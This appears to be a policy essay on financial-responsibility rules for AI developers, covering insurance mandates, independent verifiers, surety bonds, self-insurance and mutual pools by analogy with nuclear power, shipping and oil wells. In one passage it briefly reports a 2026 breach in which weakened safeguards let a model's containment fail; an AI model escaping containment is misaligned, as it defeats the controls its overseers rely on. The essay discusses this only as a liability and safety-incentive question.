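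Congress left insurance regulation mainly to the states in 1945, but it could make an exception for AI. The Treasury already keeps a list of companies that may guarantee the bonds of federal contractors, and it limits how much each may guarantee on one bond.

In the EU, an insurer licensed in one country can sell in all the others. This gives AI developers more insurers to choose from, but the insurer's supervisor may be in a different country from the victims. French builders, for example, must insure against serious defects for ten years. Some bought cheap cover from foreign insurers such as Alpha Insurance of Denmark, which went bankrupt in 2018. When a member state makes a type of insurance compulsory, it can ask to see the policy terms before insurers use them, but it still relies on the supervisor in the insurer's home country to check the insurer's finances.

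EU insurers need enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. To apply this test to AI, someone has to estimate how likely a disaster is. Suppose the invented developer with the $1 billion policy is its insurer's only customer. The $2 billion accident happens once in 100 years and the $50 billion disaster once in 1,000, so the policy pays out in full about once in 91 years. The insurer must therefore be able to lose the whole $1 billion. If its experts decide that the $2 billion accident happens only once in 300 years, the insurer expects a full payout less than once in 200 years. It then needs to survive only the $50 million accident, and its required capital falls by 95%.

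A supervisor without AI specialists could not tell which estimate was right. It could avoid the question by making the insurer hold capital and reinsurance equal to the full limit, but that would be expensive. If investors wanted an extra 8% a year for putting $1 billion at risk, the capital alone would add $80 million to the annual premium, though Trout's insurers already quoted $60 million to $100 million a year for cover of this size.

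### Weil's case for insurers instead of paid verifiers

Several American bills and laws rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), government-approved private bodies that assess AI developers. In July 2026, Weil argued in AI Frontiers that insurers should do this work instead. His main objection to IVOs is that developers would typically choose and pay them. IVOs would then have a reason to be lenient to keep their customers, and developers could look for the most lenient one. Weil compares this to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which competed for business from the banks whose securities they rated.

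An insurer that is too lenient has to pay the resulting claims, and one that charges too much loses customers. An insurer can employ the same specialists as an independent verification organization (IVO) or hire an outside firm to test the model. That firm would then answer to a client that loses money if the tests are wrong. Insurers would charge more when they could not tell how dangerous a system was, so a developer could lower its premium by letting them examine it.

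Supporters of IVOs often point to Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose safety mark appears on billions of products even though manufacturers pay for the tests. Weil replies that UL earned its reputation while it answered to the fire insurers who had founded it. Having manufacturers pay works today because the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might injure, so they want honest tests, but much of the risk from frontier AI falls on people who are not customers. Weil prefers the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety as a model. American motor insurers fund it, and it rates cars partly on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians.

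In this scheme, the government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent and followed the usual rules of conduct. Weil thinks neither task requires AI expertise, but the capital calculation above suggests that checking solvency does, unless the government requires capital for the full limit. Insurers would also have to disclose their risk assessments and would be liable for false ones. That would deter an insurer from hiding a bad test result, but not from being too optimistic, because it is hard to show that an estimate was false. If an insurer put the chance of a disaster at one in 1,000 and the disaster happened the next year, that would not prove the estimate wrong.

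The 2008 crisis is also a less helpful example for Weil than it seems, because the insurance group AIG and bond insurers such as Ambac had guaranteed many of the same kinds of securities with their own money and misjudged the risk as badly as the rating agencies did. An insurer with money at stake has a reason to be accurate but can still be wrong. Weil accepts that a financial stake is not sufficient, and wants insurers to have enough capital and developers to bear part of each loss. Schwarcz and Wolff's evidence from cyber insurance raises a similar doubt.

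### Ball's answer to lenient verifiers

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a government commission license several private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers every year. Developers would join voluntarily. In return, a certified developer would be immune from tort claims over other people's misuse of its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

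Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone network. A fraudster's victims cannot sue the phone company, and Ball thinks AI developers likewise should not have to answer for everything people do with a general-purpose technology. Private bodies could also try different methods and change them faster than an agency could. Ball recalls that the expansion of liability in the 1980s left vaccine makers, day-care providers and towns unable to afford insurance. If AI developers could not afford insurance under a mandate, they would have to stop work.

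Ball proposes to deter leniency by punishing a lax body's customers. If the commission revoked a body's licence for negligence, every developer that body had certified would lose its immunity. Suppose two developers choose the most lenient body, and one causes a disaster that a proper audit would have prevented. The other would lose its immunity too, so both have a reason to avoid a body with a bad reputation.

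Revoking a body's licence might work when the body has one or two customers. But if it certified four of the five largest developers, revocation would expose most of the industry to lawsuits, so the commission might be reluctant to act. Ball calls the mechanism blunt and intends it only for serious misconduct.

The immunity would also remove much of the liability that a catastrophe policy is supposed to cover. If a criminal used a certified model to make a biological weapon, the victims could not sue a developer that had been merely careless, and its insurer would owe them nothing. The immunity would not protect the refrigeration agent's developer, because nobody misused the agent. Ball suggests legislators could limit the immunity to smaller losses, for example property damage below $500 million, which would preserve the case for insuring against catastrophes.

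### The verification laws

California's SB 813 originally resembled Ball's plan. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) describes a version that gave developers immunity for certified systems. By May 2025, legislators had reduced this to a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The governor signed a much weaker version on 9 September 2026, although Weil's essay describes the bill as having failed.

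The final text of SB 813 gives developers no immunity and does not require them to hire an IVO (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). In a lawsuit, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome. A developer may pay its IVO a market rate, but the fee cannot depend on the result. This prevents the most blatant kind of bribery, though an IVO may still worry about losing a customer. CIO Dive reports that a companion law creates a state register of AI auditors.

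Three Republicans and three Democrats in Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 as the successor to the Great American AI Act draft. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the largest developers to hire a federally licensed IVO. The requirement covers companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. The IVO would have to report to the Commerce Department at least every six months, and the department could order extra assessments to check its findings.

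The department would have to revoke an IVO's licence if the models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives the IVO a reason to report every weakness it can find rather than be lenient with developers.

But the bill makes licensed IVOs immune from claims over the catastrophes they fail to prevent. The only exception is for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, which victims must prove by clear and convincing evidence. If an IVO carelessly approved a model that then caused $50 billion in property damage, it would owe the owners nothing. Weil wants verifiers to pay for their mistakes, so this clause is almost the reverse of his proposal. He still thinks Congress could connect the bill to compulsory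 insurance with a single amendment.

Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) sets up a trial of IVOs from October 2027 to March 2031. Each applicant must define an acceptable level of risk for every harm it intends to check, and choose measurements that show whether models meet it. The consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs, according to an official analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026).

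The law replaced a similar plan from earlier in the year, which the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) describes. Under that plan, a developer could use its verification as evidence in some private lawsuits over injury or property damage, but not against the state. The developer lost this benefit if it had been reckless or had ignored the IVO's corrections. The state could withdraw an IVO's approval if a verified model caused the kind of harm the IVO was supposed to prevent and poor methods were to blame.

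A simpler remedy for leniency is to stop developers from choosing their own verifiers. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their auditors, who often reported illegal emissions as legal. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings, the auditors reported far more truthfully and the factories polluted less. A government could assign IVOs the same way. Emissions are much easier to recheck than the risk of an AI catastrophe, but the experiment suggests that a government may be able to address Weil's main objection to IVOs without insurance.

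### Losses larger than the insurer's capital

Weil concedes that insurance does little about extreme risks. If a catastrophe would cost more than an insurer could pay, he writes, the insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. Such risks are therefore unlikely to affect the premium.

The problem is worst when the insurer has little capital. Suppose an insurer with $100 million in capital sells the hypothetical developer a $1 billion policy for $60 million a year. In almost nine years out of ten, it pays no claims, and its owners can take out the profits. They lose the same $100 million whether the $2 billion accident or the $50 billion disaster happens. Strict capital rules would raise the insurer's stake to $1 billion, far more than an auditor usually has at risk, so in that respect Weil's comparison is unfair to insurers.

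But the insurer's stake still does not grow with the damage. The $50 billion disaster accounts for only one-sixteenth of the insurer's expected payments, so a precaution that halved the chance of that disaster would save the insurer $500,000 a year and the public $25 million. If the precaution cost $5 million, the insurer would have no financial reason to insist on it.

Weil replies that the precautions that prevent ordinary claims also prevent catastrophes. He cites a breach in July 2026 involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which safeguards had been weakened and a model's containment failed. The same failures could cause much greater harm. This is a good argument for security against theft and for monitoring agents, but a weaker one for safeguards that stop a model from helping to make biological weapons, because those safeguards prevent very few ordinary claims.

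For these risks, Weil wants targeted public oversight as well as disclosure by insurers. The government would then need AI experts, which removes part of the advantage he claims for insurance. But the FRONTIER Act would let the government act on their advice by allowing the Commerce Secretary to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, even if its insurer was willing to keep covering it.

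## Bonds, letters of credit and self-insurance

A company that cannot find an insurer, or does not want one, may still be able to satisfy a financial responsibility law. Under the US Oil Pollution Act, which covers spills from ships, companies can use insurance, surety bonds, guarantees, letters of credit and self-insurance, alone or in combination. All of these are meant to ensure that victims get paid, but some are much more reliable than others.

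### How the alternatives work

Suppose a law requires a company to prove that it can pay $5 million.

With a surety bond, a third party, usually an insurer, promises to pay if the company fails to. The company must then repay the surety, so the surety examines it much as a lender would. Sureties typically charge a financially sound company 1% to 3% of the bond a year, or $50,000 to $150,000 for a $5 million bond. Boomhower (2015), in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*, notes that sureties can also inspect a company, charge it more after accidents and demand collateral, sometimes from outside the business.

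A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay when someone presents specified documents. Boomhower treats it as nearly the same as a surety bond, and the fees are similar. But a surety can investigate and dispute a claim, while a bank has to pay once the documents meet the letter's terms. The bank also normally counts the letter's amount against the company's borrowing limit.

Putting $5 million of cash in trust is the safest arrangement for victims and usually the most expensive for the company. If the company could earn 12% a year on the money in its own business and the trust earns 4%, the company gives up $400,000 a year.

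A parent company can guarantee its subsidiary's debts at almost no cost. The guarantee stops a rich group from avoiding liability by operating through a poor subsidiary, but it fails if the same accident bankrupts the parent.

Despite the name, self-insurance involves no insurance. The regulator examines the company's accounts and, if the company appears to have enough money, issues a certificate accepting its own promise to pay. The company pays for an audit and may also pay a fee.

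| Instrument | Who holds the money before an accident | Who bears the loss if the company fails | Who watches the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surety bond | The surety | The surety, after using any collateral | The surety, which looks mainly at finances |
| Letter of credit | The bank | The bank, after using any collateral | The bank, which looks only at finances |
| Cash in trust | A trustee | The company's owners and other creditors, who cannot use the cash | Nobody, though the company's own money is at risk |
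| Parent guarantee | The parent | The parent | The parent, if it chooses to |
| Self-insurance certificate | The company | The victims | The regulator, which looks at the accounts |

### Following a $5 million claim

Suppose a company's driverless car injures a pedestrian, and a court awards the pedestrian $5 million. If the company is bankrupt, it has $1 million left to pay debts of $10 million, including the award, so each creditor receives 10% of its claim. The table ignores deductibles and collateral.

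| Proof the company gave | If the company is solvent | If the company is bankrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance policy | The insurer pays $5 million | The insurer pays $5 million |
| Surety bond | The company pays $5 million | The surety pays $5 million and recovers $500,000 from the company |
| Self-insurance certificate | The company pays $5 million | The pedestrian receives $500,000 |

The pedestrian loses money only if the company was self-insured and went bankrupt, which is the situation financial responsibility laws are meant to deal with.

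A bond gives a solvent company more reason to prevent accidents than an insurance policy does, because the company ultimately pays for them. This advantage disappears if the company has few assets and the surety holds no collateral. The surety then bears nearly the whole loss, as an insurer would, and has the same need to monitor the company or charge it according to its risk. If the owner pledges collateral from outside the business, such as a house, the owner has a strong reason to prevent accidents even if the company owns almost nothing.

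### Driverless cars in California

Before testing driverless cars on public roads in California, a manufacturer must prove that it can pay $5 million in damages for injury, death or property damage. California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a draft of the state's latest rules, allows an insurance policy, a surety bond or a certificate of self-insurance, but not a deposit in place of the bond. The final rules, which the state approved in April 2026, keep the same three options, according to Inside Global Tech.

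The $5 million minimum does not increase with the number of cars, and damages from a single accident can exceed it. In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Cruise reportedly settled the claim for between $8 million and $12 million. It could afford to because it had a wealthy parent company, but a start-up with only the minimum bond might have left the pedestrian with little more than half that amount.

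A bond can also pay slowly. For cars in commercial service, the California Code of Regulations makes the surety liable when the manufacturer fails to pay a final judgment. An injured person may therefore have to wait for a trial and an appeal before collecting anything from the surety.

California can accept self-insurance without leaving the company unsupervised, because it does not depend on insurers or sureties to keep the cars safe. The Department of Motor Vehicles issues the permits, and the new rules require a manufacturer to submit a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that its driving system does not pose an unreasonable risk. Trout's narrow mandate could not allow self-insurance in the same way, because it relies on insurers to inspect developers.

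### Balance-sheet tests for ships

The United States requires most ships over 300 gross tons, and oil tankers over 100, to have a certificate showing that their operators can pay for a spill up to the legal limit of their liability. The Coast Guard issues the certificates, and operators can qualify by submitting their financial accounts.

The test appears in the Code of Federal Regulations' *How to establish and maintain evidence of financial responsibility*. An operator must have enough net worth (assets minus debts) and enough working capital (assets it can soon turn into cash minus debts it must soon pay), both in the United States. The working capital requirement is useful because an operator whose only assets are ships might take months to raise cash after a spill.

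An operator that self-insures needs only enough to cover the ship with the largest potential liability. Suppose it has three ships with potential liabilities of $100 million, $60 million and $40 million. It qualifies with $100 million, although two spills in the same year could cost it $160 million. If three separate subsidiaries operated the ships and their parent guaranteed all three, the parent would need $200 million. The rule is therefore stricter for guarantees than for self-insurance.

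Self-insurers must file audited accounts within 90 days of the end of each financial year. An operator whose net worth is less than ten times the required amount must also confirm halfway through the year that it still meets the minimum. An operator that learns it has fallen below the minimum must report this within five days, and the Coast Guard can then revoke its certificate.

These checks rely on operators to report bad news about themselves. When the Coast Guard proposed stricter reporting rules in 2020, it said some operators had failed to report changes in their finances or the sale of a ship. In some cases, officials could not confirm that anyone was able to pay, which delayed the response to a spill.

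In 2021, the Coast Guard removed surety bonds from its list of standard methods for showing financial responsibility after finding that ship operators rarely used them, although one commenter disagreed (Federal Register, 2021). An operator can still ask permission to use one, but must apply at least 90 days before it needs the certificate.

### What happened when Texas required bonds

The best evidence on bonds comes from oil and gas wells. When a well stops producing, its owner is supposed to plug it with cement, which costs thousands of dollars. If the owner goes out of business first, the state has to plug the well, often after it has begun to leak. Such "orphan wells" caused 17% of the groundwater contamination that officials traced to the Texas oil and gas industry between 1983 and 2008.

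The federal government has required drillers on public land to post bonds since the 1920s, partly because many gas producers are too small to pay for the damage they cause, as The Hamilton Project (2023) explains. Texas required bonds from some producers in 1991, and a law passed in 2001 extended the requirement to all of them. A producer could post a single bond for all its wells: $25,000 for up to 10 wells, $50,000 for up to 99, or $250,000 for 100 or more.

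*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) used the timing of this law to measure its effects. Producers had to comply when they renewed their annual licences, between March 2002 and February 2003. The renewal month depended on when a company had first applied for a licence, so it had little to do with how large or careful the company was. Boomhower could therefore compare the output of producers that already had bonds with that of similar producers that did not yet need them.

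The requirement caused about 6% of producers to leave the industry. Most were small, and they tended to have worse environmental records. Boomhower's online appendix shows that 28.3% of the smallest fifth of producers left in the year the rule took effect, compared with 16.5% the year before. Among the largest fifth, the rate rose only from 7.0% to 7.1%.

Companies in the smallest fifth each had less than about $27,000 in yearly revenue, so their departure cost the economy little. Small producers that stayed cut their output by about 5%, and most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records. Some of the companies that left would probably have left soon anyway, since the overall exit rate fell to 5.5% the following year, well below its level before the law.

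The number of wells orphaned by departing companies also fell, from about 16 a month to about three, and violations of water protection rules fell by 25%. A chart in the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) shows that violations fell among small drillers but not among large ones, which makes it more likely that the law was responsible.

Blowouts, in which drillers lose control of the pressure in a well, fell by 69%, or by 51% after Boomhower allowed for changes in neighbouring Louisiana. This result is less certain than the one for orphan wells because Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to individual companies. The fall was also measured from June 2001, nine months before the first producers needed bonds under the new law. Companies may have prepared early, but something else may also have made drilling safer.

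For AI, the Texas study provides evidence that the Michigan fuel-tank study could not, because many Texas producers had posted no bond before the law. It suggests that requiring financial security can reduce harm, and that much of the benefit comes from removing companies that were profitable only because they could leave their costs to others. But the study is weaker evidence about disasters, because Texas bonds mainly guarantee a known and fairly cheap task. A blowout can cost tens of millions of dollars, far more than the largest standard bond.

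Bonds are often too small even for routine clean-up. *Fueling Failure*, a report by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, examined the largest oil and gas bankruptcies from 2018 to 2020. The companies had bought $281 million in bonds but estimated their environmental liabilities at $1.6 billion.

Companies can also transfer their liabilities to someone poorer. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that low-value wells are especially likely to go to low-value companies. Transferred wells are also less likely to be plugged later. An AI developer might similarly sell an ageing model to a company with no assets, so the law should require the buyer to provide its own proof of financial responsibility before the seller's obligation ends.

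### Coal companies that guaranteed themselves

American coal companies must guarantee that they will restore the land they mine. Several states allowed large companies to "self-bond" by passing a balance-sheet test and promising to pay. Three of the largest, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, went bankrupt between August 2015 and April 2016. Together they had about $2 billion in self-bonds, with no money set aside.

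In Wyoming, Alpha had $411 million in self-bonds. State officials concluded in May 2015 that Alpha no longer qualified for self-bonding and gave it 90 days to find another form of security. Alpha had not done so when it filed for bankruptcy in August. The state settled for a priority claim of up to $61 million, about 15% of the total, while the company reorganised.

The public did not have to pay the $2 billion, because the companies, or the new owners of their mines, eventually replaced most of the self-bonds with other security. The mines were still worth running, so someone was willing to take on their clean-up costs. Still, Wyoming had noticed the problem before the bankruptcy and could do little, because a company that fails a balance-sheet test usually cannot afford a bond.

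### Self-insurance for frontier developers

Coal companies declined over several years, but a frontier AI developer could fail a balance-sheet test overnight. If the law required proof of $1 billion, a developer with a net worth of $30 billion would pass easily every year. If one of its models then caused $50 billion of damage, the developer's debts would exceed its assets, and a rule requiring it to report the shortfall within five days would not help the victims.

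A large AI developer could easily pay for a $50 million accident. Requiring insurance for losses of that size would make the developer pay for the insurer's costs and profits as well, and would weaken its incentive to take care. It therefore makes sense to accept self-insurance for smaller losses and require outside money for larger ones. A law that set the total at $1 billion might let the developer cover the first $100 million itself, and require an insurance policy, a letter of credit or cash in trust for the other $900 million.

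The developer might prefer a letter of credit. At a 1% fee, it would cost $9 million a year, compared with $54 million to $90 million for an insurance policy at the prices insurers suggested to Trout. But a bank would charge so little only if it thought the developer could probably repay it, and the developer could not do so after a $50 billion disaster. A bank that understood this would charge more or ask for collateral. If it demanded the full $900 million in cash, the developer would be little better off than with a trust.

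A bank that did not understand the risk might sell a letter of credit cheaply. Victims would still get their money as long as the bank survived, but the developer would not pay for the risk it created, and nobody would inspect its models.

### Bonds for small deployers

Small deployers have the opposite problem. The refrigeration company, with $2 million in assets, could not pass a balance-sheet test for $10 million. It would also have trouble getting a bond, because it could not repay a surety $10 million. The surety might ask for most of that sum as collateral, which the company does not have, or for a personal guarantee from the company's owners.

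An insurer does not expect its customers to repay the claims it covers, so it can sell a poor company a policy if the premiums from many similar companies cover those claims. If priced like technology companies' professional liability insurance, $10 million of cover would cost between $30,000 and $300,000 a year. But if insurers exclude AI, a poor deployer may have no affordable option. Allowing other forms of proof helps rich companies, by giving them more choice, much more than it helps poor ones.

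### Designing a bond for AI developers

California's rule allows developers of one kind of AI to post bonds. Proposals covering AI more broadly are less specific. Hanson's "foom" proposal, for example, allows for a bond but does not include a design for one.

A workable bond needs an amount, an event that makes the surety pay, and a date when the obligation ends. These are easy to choose for an oil well. Texas sets the amount by the number of wells, the surety pays if the company abandons one, and the company no longer needs the bond once it has plugged them all. For an AI developer, a court judgment could trigger payment, as it does for driverless cars in California. Setting the amount would raise the same difficulties as setting an insurance minimum.

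The bond's end date depends on how the developer releases its model. If the developer runs the model on its own computers, it can switch the model off, and the bond could end a few years later, once victims have had time to sue. A developer that has published the model's weights cannot switch off the copies other people have downloaded.

Under the Future of Life Institute's model bill, a bond for such a developer would have to last at least eleven years: five for a catastrophe to occur and six for victims to sue. If the developer put $100 million of cash in trust for that long, it would give up about $88 million in earnings at the 8% yearly cost used earlier. A large company might accept that cost, but it would probably stop a university or a small start-up from publishing a model.

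## Mutual pools and payments collected after a disaster

Bonds and trusts set aside one company's money before an accident. A group of companies can instead share the cost after one of them causes a disaster, so that none has to set aside billions of dollars in advance. American nuclear plant owners have done this since 1975, and shipowners have shared claims since the nineteenth century. Several recent proposals would have AI developers do the same.

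### Nuclear power's shared bill

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to ensure that victims of a nuclear accident would be paid and that fear of enormous claims would not keep private companies out of the industry. Insurers would sell only $60 million of cover, so the government promised another $500 million and capped liability at the total. According to a 2021 Nuclear Regulatory Commission report to Congress, lawmakers began replacing the federal money in 1975 with a charge on the whole industry, and by November 1982 there were enough large reactors for the charge to replace it completely.

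The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describe what would happen after an accident today:

1. The insurers of the site where the accident happened pay the first $500 million.
2. The owners of all large reactors split the rest equally between their reactors, up to about $158 million each. This charge is called a retrospective premium. With 95 reactors in the pool, it could raise about $15 billion.
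3. If that is not enough, owners pay a surcharge of up to 5%, which brings the total to about $16.3 billion.
4. The industry's liability ends there. Congress has committed itself to considering further relief, but the law does not specify where the money would come from.

Suppose an accident does $10 billion of damage. After the insurers have paid $500 million, owners owe $100 million for each reactor. A company with one reactor pays $100 million and a company with 20 reactors pays $2 billion, regardless of which company caused the accident.

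Victims would have to wait for much of this money. According to the eCFR, an owner has to pay at most $24,714,000 per reactor in one calendar year, so the last of the $100 million would arrive in the fifth year. Owners must show every year that they could pay, for example with a surety bond, a letter of credit or accounts showing they could raise the cash within three months. If an owner defaults, the commission can pay on its behalf, take a lien on all its property and eventually terminate its licence.

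The first $500 million also comes from a pool. American Nuclear Insurers acts for a group of insurance companies (23 in 2019), each of which owes only its own share of a claim. In 1998 these companies kept 31% of the risk and passed the rest to reinsurers. By 2019 they kept 66%, because large insurers had grown more comfortable with nuclear liability. That is encouraging for AI, but the total cover has not kept up with inflation. Insurers offered $60 million in 1957, equal to $546 million in 2019 dollars, but in 2019 they offered $450 million.

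### Payments so far and the hidden subsidy

The largest payments followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurance adjusters gave evacuated families money for living expenses and later reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages. The insurers paid about $71 million in all, including legal costs, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003. They had $140 million available, so reactor owners did not have to contribute. No accident since has exceeded the first layer, and nobody knows how smoothly the commission could collect $15 billion.

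The Fukushima disaster of 2011 released radioactive material from three reactors and caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the liability limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion, because the owners would pay a separate round of premiums for each of the three reactors.

Critics call the cap a hidden subsidy, since owners do not have to insure against damage above it. The economist Anthony Heyes, writing in Regulation (2002), points out that if the government paid for his car insurance, he would benefit whether or not he crashed. The subsidy's value is much harder to estimate. One academic study put it at up to $33 million per reactor a year. Heyes and a co-author found an error in that study and cut the estimate to about a tenth, but Heyes now considers both figures unreliable. They were extrapolated from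 the premiums insurers charge for the cover they do sell, on the assumption that those insurers know the true risk.

The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis*, from 2008, started from engineering studies of possible accidents instead. It put the subsidy at about $600,000 per reactor a year, less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new plant. This figure is also doubtful, because the office expected a $500 billion accident three times in 100 million years, which averages only $15,000 a year, and it did not explain the other $585,000. Nobody has comparable engineering studies for frontier AI, so a legislature that capped developers' liability would know even less about how large a subsidy it was giving them.

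Owners also buy much more insurance for their own losses than for harm to others. The commission requires at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each site, to pay for stabilising and cleaning up a damaged reactor. The Union of Concerned Scientists notes that far more of this cover is available than the maximum the industry says it can get for liability. If a regulator asks AI insurers how much cover they can sell, their answer may also depend partly on how much their customers want to buy.

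### Five AI developers and an $8 billion loss

Suppose five AI developers form a similar pool. Each has $1 billion of private cover, and one of them causes $8 billion of damage. Its insurer pays $1 billion, and the five developers split the other $7 billion, so each owes $1.4 billion.

If the accident bankrupts the developer that caused it, the law has to specify who pays its share. If each developer owes only its own share, the victims are $1.4 billion short. If the other four must cover the missing share, they pay $1.75 billion each. With a cap of $1.5 billion per developer, the four would pay $6 billion in total, leaving the victims $1 billion short. The government could also advance the missing money, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can, but it would then have to try to recover $1.4 billion from a bankrupt company.

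The nuclear pool loses about 1% of its money when the owner of a single reactor fails, while the AI pool, with five developers, loses a fifth when one of them fails, and the others may be in trouble at the same time. After Fukushima, Japan eventually shut down all its reactors, including the undamaged ones. If a government responded to an AI disaster by suspending every frontier model, all five developers would lose their income just when they had to pay into the pool.

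Equal sharing also gives a rich developer less reason to be careful. If the chance of the accident is 1% a year and a precaution would halve it, a developer that had to pay the whole $7 billion would save an average of $35 million a year by taking the precaution. In the pool it would save only $7 million, because its competitors would pay four-fifths of the bill. The nuclear scheme has the same weakness, though an owner whose reactor melts down also loses the reactor. An AI developer might still be able to patch its model and put it back on sale.

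Equal shares look fair among five companies of the same size, but few industries have companies so evenly matched. The table shows three ways to divide the $7 billion. In this example, company D spends heavily on training models but has few customers so far.

| Developer | Share of revenue | Share of computing power | Owes if shares are equal | Owes by revenue | Owes by computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
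| A | 40% | 30% | $1.4 billion | $2.8 billion | $2.1 billion |
| B | 30% | 25% | $1.4 billion | $2.1 billion | $1.75 billion |
| C | 15% | 20% | $1.4 billion | $1.05 billion | $1.4 billion |
| D | 10% | 20% | $1.4 billion | $0.7 billion | $1.4 billion |
| E | 5% | 5% | $1.4 billion | $0.35 billion | $0.35 billion |

Revenue is a reasonable guide to what a company can pay, and it is easy to audit. Computing power is a better guide to how capable a company's models are likely to be, and so to how much damage they could do. But neither depends on how careful the company is. If company D doubled its spending on safety, it would owe the same amount. The pool could give discounts for good safety practices, but someone would have to judge those practices, and the companies being judged would also be paying for each other's discounts.

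### How shipowners share claims

Shipowners share claims through mutual insurers known as protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs. *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) traces them to 1855, the year after a British law exposed shipowners to large new claims that ordinary marine insurers did not want to cover. An international group of twelve clubs now covers about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage, according to *International Group signs off reinsurance cover for 2026/27* (Intelligent Insurer, 2025).

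The clubs pass the cost of a large claim through several layers. Under the terms for 2026/27, which the UK P&I Club sets out, they would divide a $3 billion claim like this:

| Part of the claim | Who pays |
|---|---|
| First $10 million | The shipowner's own club |
| Next $90 million | All the clubs together |
| Next $2.25 billion | The group's main reinsurance |
| Last $650 million | Extra reinsurance, which the clubs buy together |

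The group also owns a captive insurer, Hydra, which keeps some of the risk, as Skuld's *International Group Reinsurance Programme* (2025) explains. The extra reinsurance runs out when a claim reaches $3.35 billion. Above that, the clubs can demand more money from every member, which the London P&I Club calls an overspill call. According to Afroze, the group could pay at most about $9 billion on one claim.

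A club can also make members pay more for a year in which claims turn out to be high. A shipowner that leaves remains liable for the years in which it was a member unless it pays a "release call". West P&I currently sets the release call at 7.5% of a member's estimated premium for 2024/25 and 15% for each of the next two years. An AI pool would need a similar rule, or a developer might leave as soon as it heard that a competitor's model was behaving strangely.

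The clubs regularly pay large claims together, unlike the nuclear owners. The International Group of P&I Clubs' *Reinsurance contract (GXL) structure for 2025/26 finalised* (2024) reported a rise in shared claims in 2024/25, the year in which a container ship brought down the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore. West P&I later described it as the pool's most expensive year on record at that stage. Reinsurers still sold the group $250 million more cover for 2026/27 than for the year before.

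The shipowners' insurance clubs are better evidence than Price-Anderson that competitors can share big losses. But the clubs insure thousands of ships and have more than a century of claims to learn from, and one bankrupt shipowner hardly affects the others. A pool of five AI developers would have none of these advantages.

### Pools proposed for AI

In the most recent proposal, *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026) call for frontier developers to own a mutual insurer that would enforce safety standards, have members review each other's incidents and pay for shared safety research. They argue that courts are too slow and too poorly equipped for this work, and that most lawsuits end in settlements drafted by lawyers, without an expert investigation into what went wrong. All three work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company,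 which could gain business if insurers took on this role.

*Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, an earlier article by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, uses the example of the Philadelphia Contributionship, a fire insurance mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in 1752. It encouraged people to build in brick and helped improve firefighters' equipment. But in 1781 it stopped insuring houses with trees in front of them, and some owners who wanted to keep their trees founded a rival insurer. A strict AI mutual might lose members the same way unless the law required frontier developers to belong.

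Friedman (2025), in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, proposes making frontier developers jointly liable for whatever a competitor cannot pay after a catastrophe. Unlike in the nuclear scheme, the company at fault pays first. Suppose the developer that caused the $8 billion loss has $3 billion in assets. Its insurer pays $1 billion, the developer pays all $3 billion of its assets, and the other four developers share the remaining $4 billion. The developer therefore has as much to lose as it would without the pool, and the victims are paid in full.

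Friedman would set each company's share by its estimated risk, using a formula based on measures such as computing power and revenue from AI products. This approach is modeled on the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which charges American banks according to their risk. The FDIC can base its assessments on detailed financial data and many past bank failures, whereas computing power and revenue mainly measure an AI company's size.

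*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler 2025) proposes three tiers: compulsory private insurance for frontier developers, an industry pool, and federally backed reinsurance for the worst disasters. The pool would pay for recurring losses that fall short of a catastrophe. This is almost the opposite of the nuclear scheme, where ordinary insurers cover smaller claims and the pool is kept for disasters. Managers of a pool for frequent losses would learn from claims much faster than managers of a disaster pool, which would be useful if insurers continued to exclude AI from their policies. But if private insurers were willing to cover those losses, the pool would duplicate their coverage.

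Afroze's pools would cover developers and deployers in finance, health care and human resources. Membership would be compulsory above certain thresholds, such as using AI for more than 10,000 employment decisions a year, because Afroze expects that only the riskiest companies would join voluntarily. Each pool would pay the first $50 million of a claim, all the pools would share the next $450 million, and reinsurers would cover anything above that. Victims would claim directly from the pool without proving fault, much as they would from a compensation fund. The pool could then recover the money from a member that had been careless or had broken its rules.

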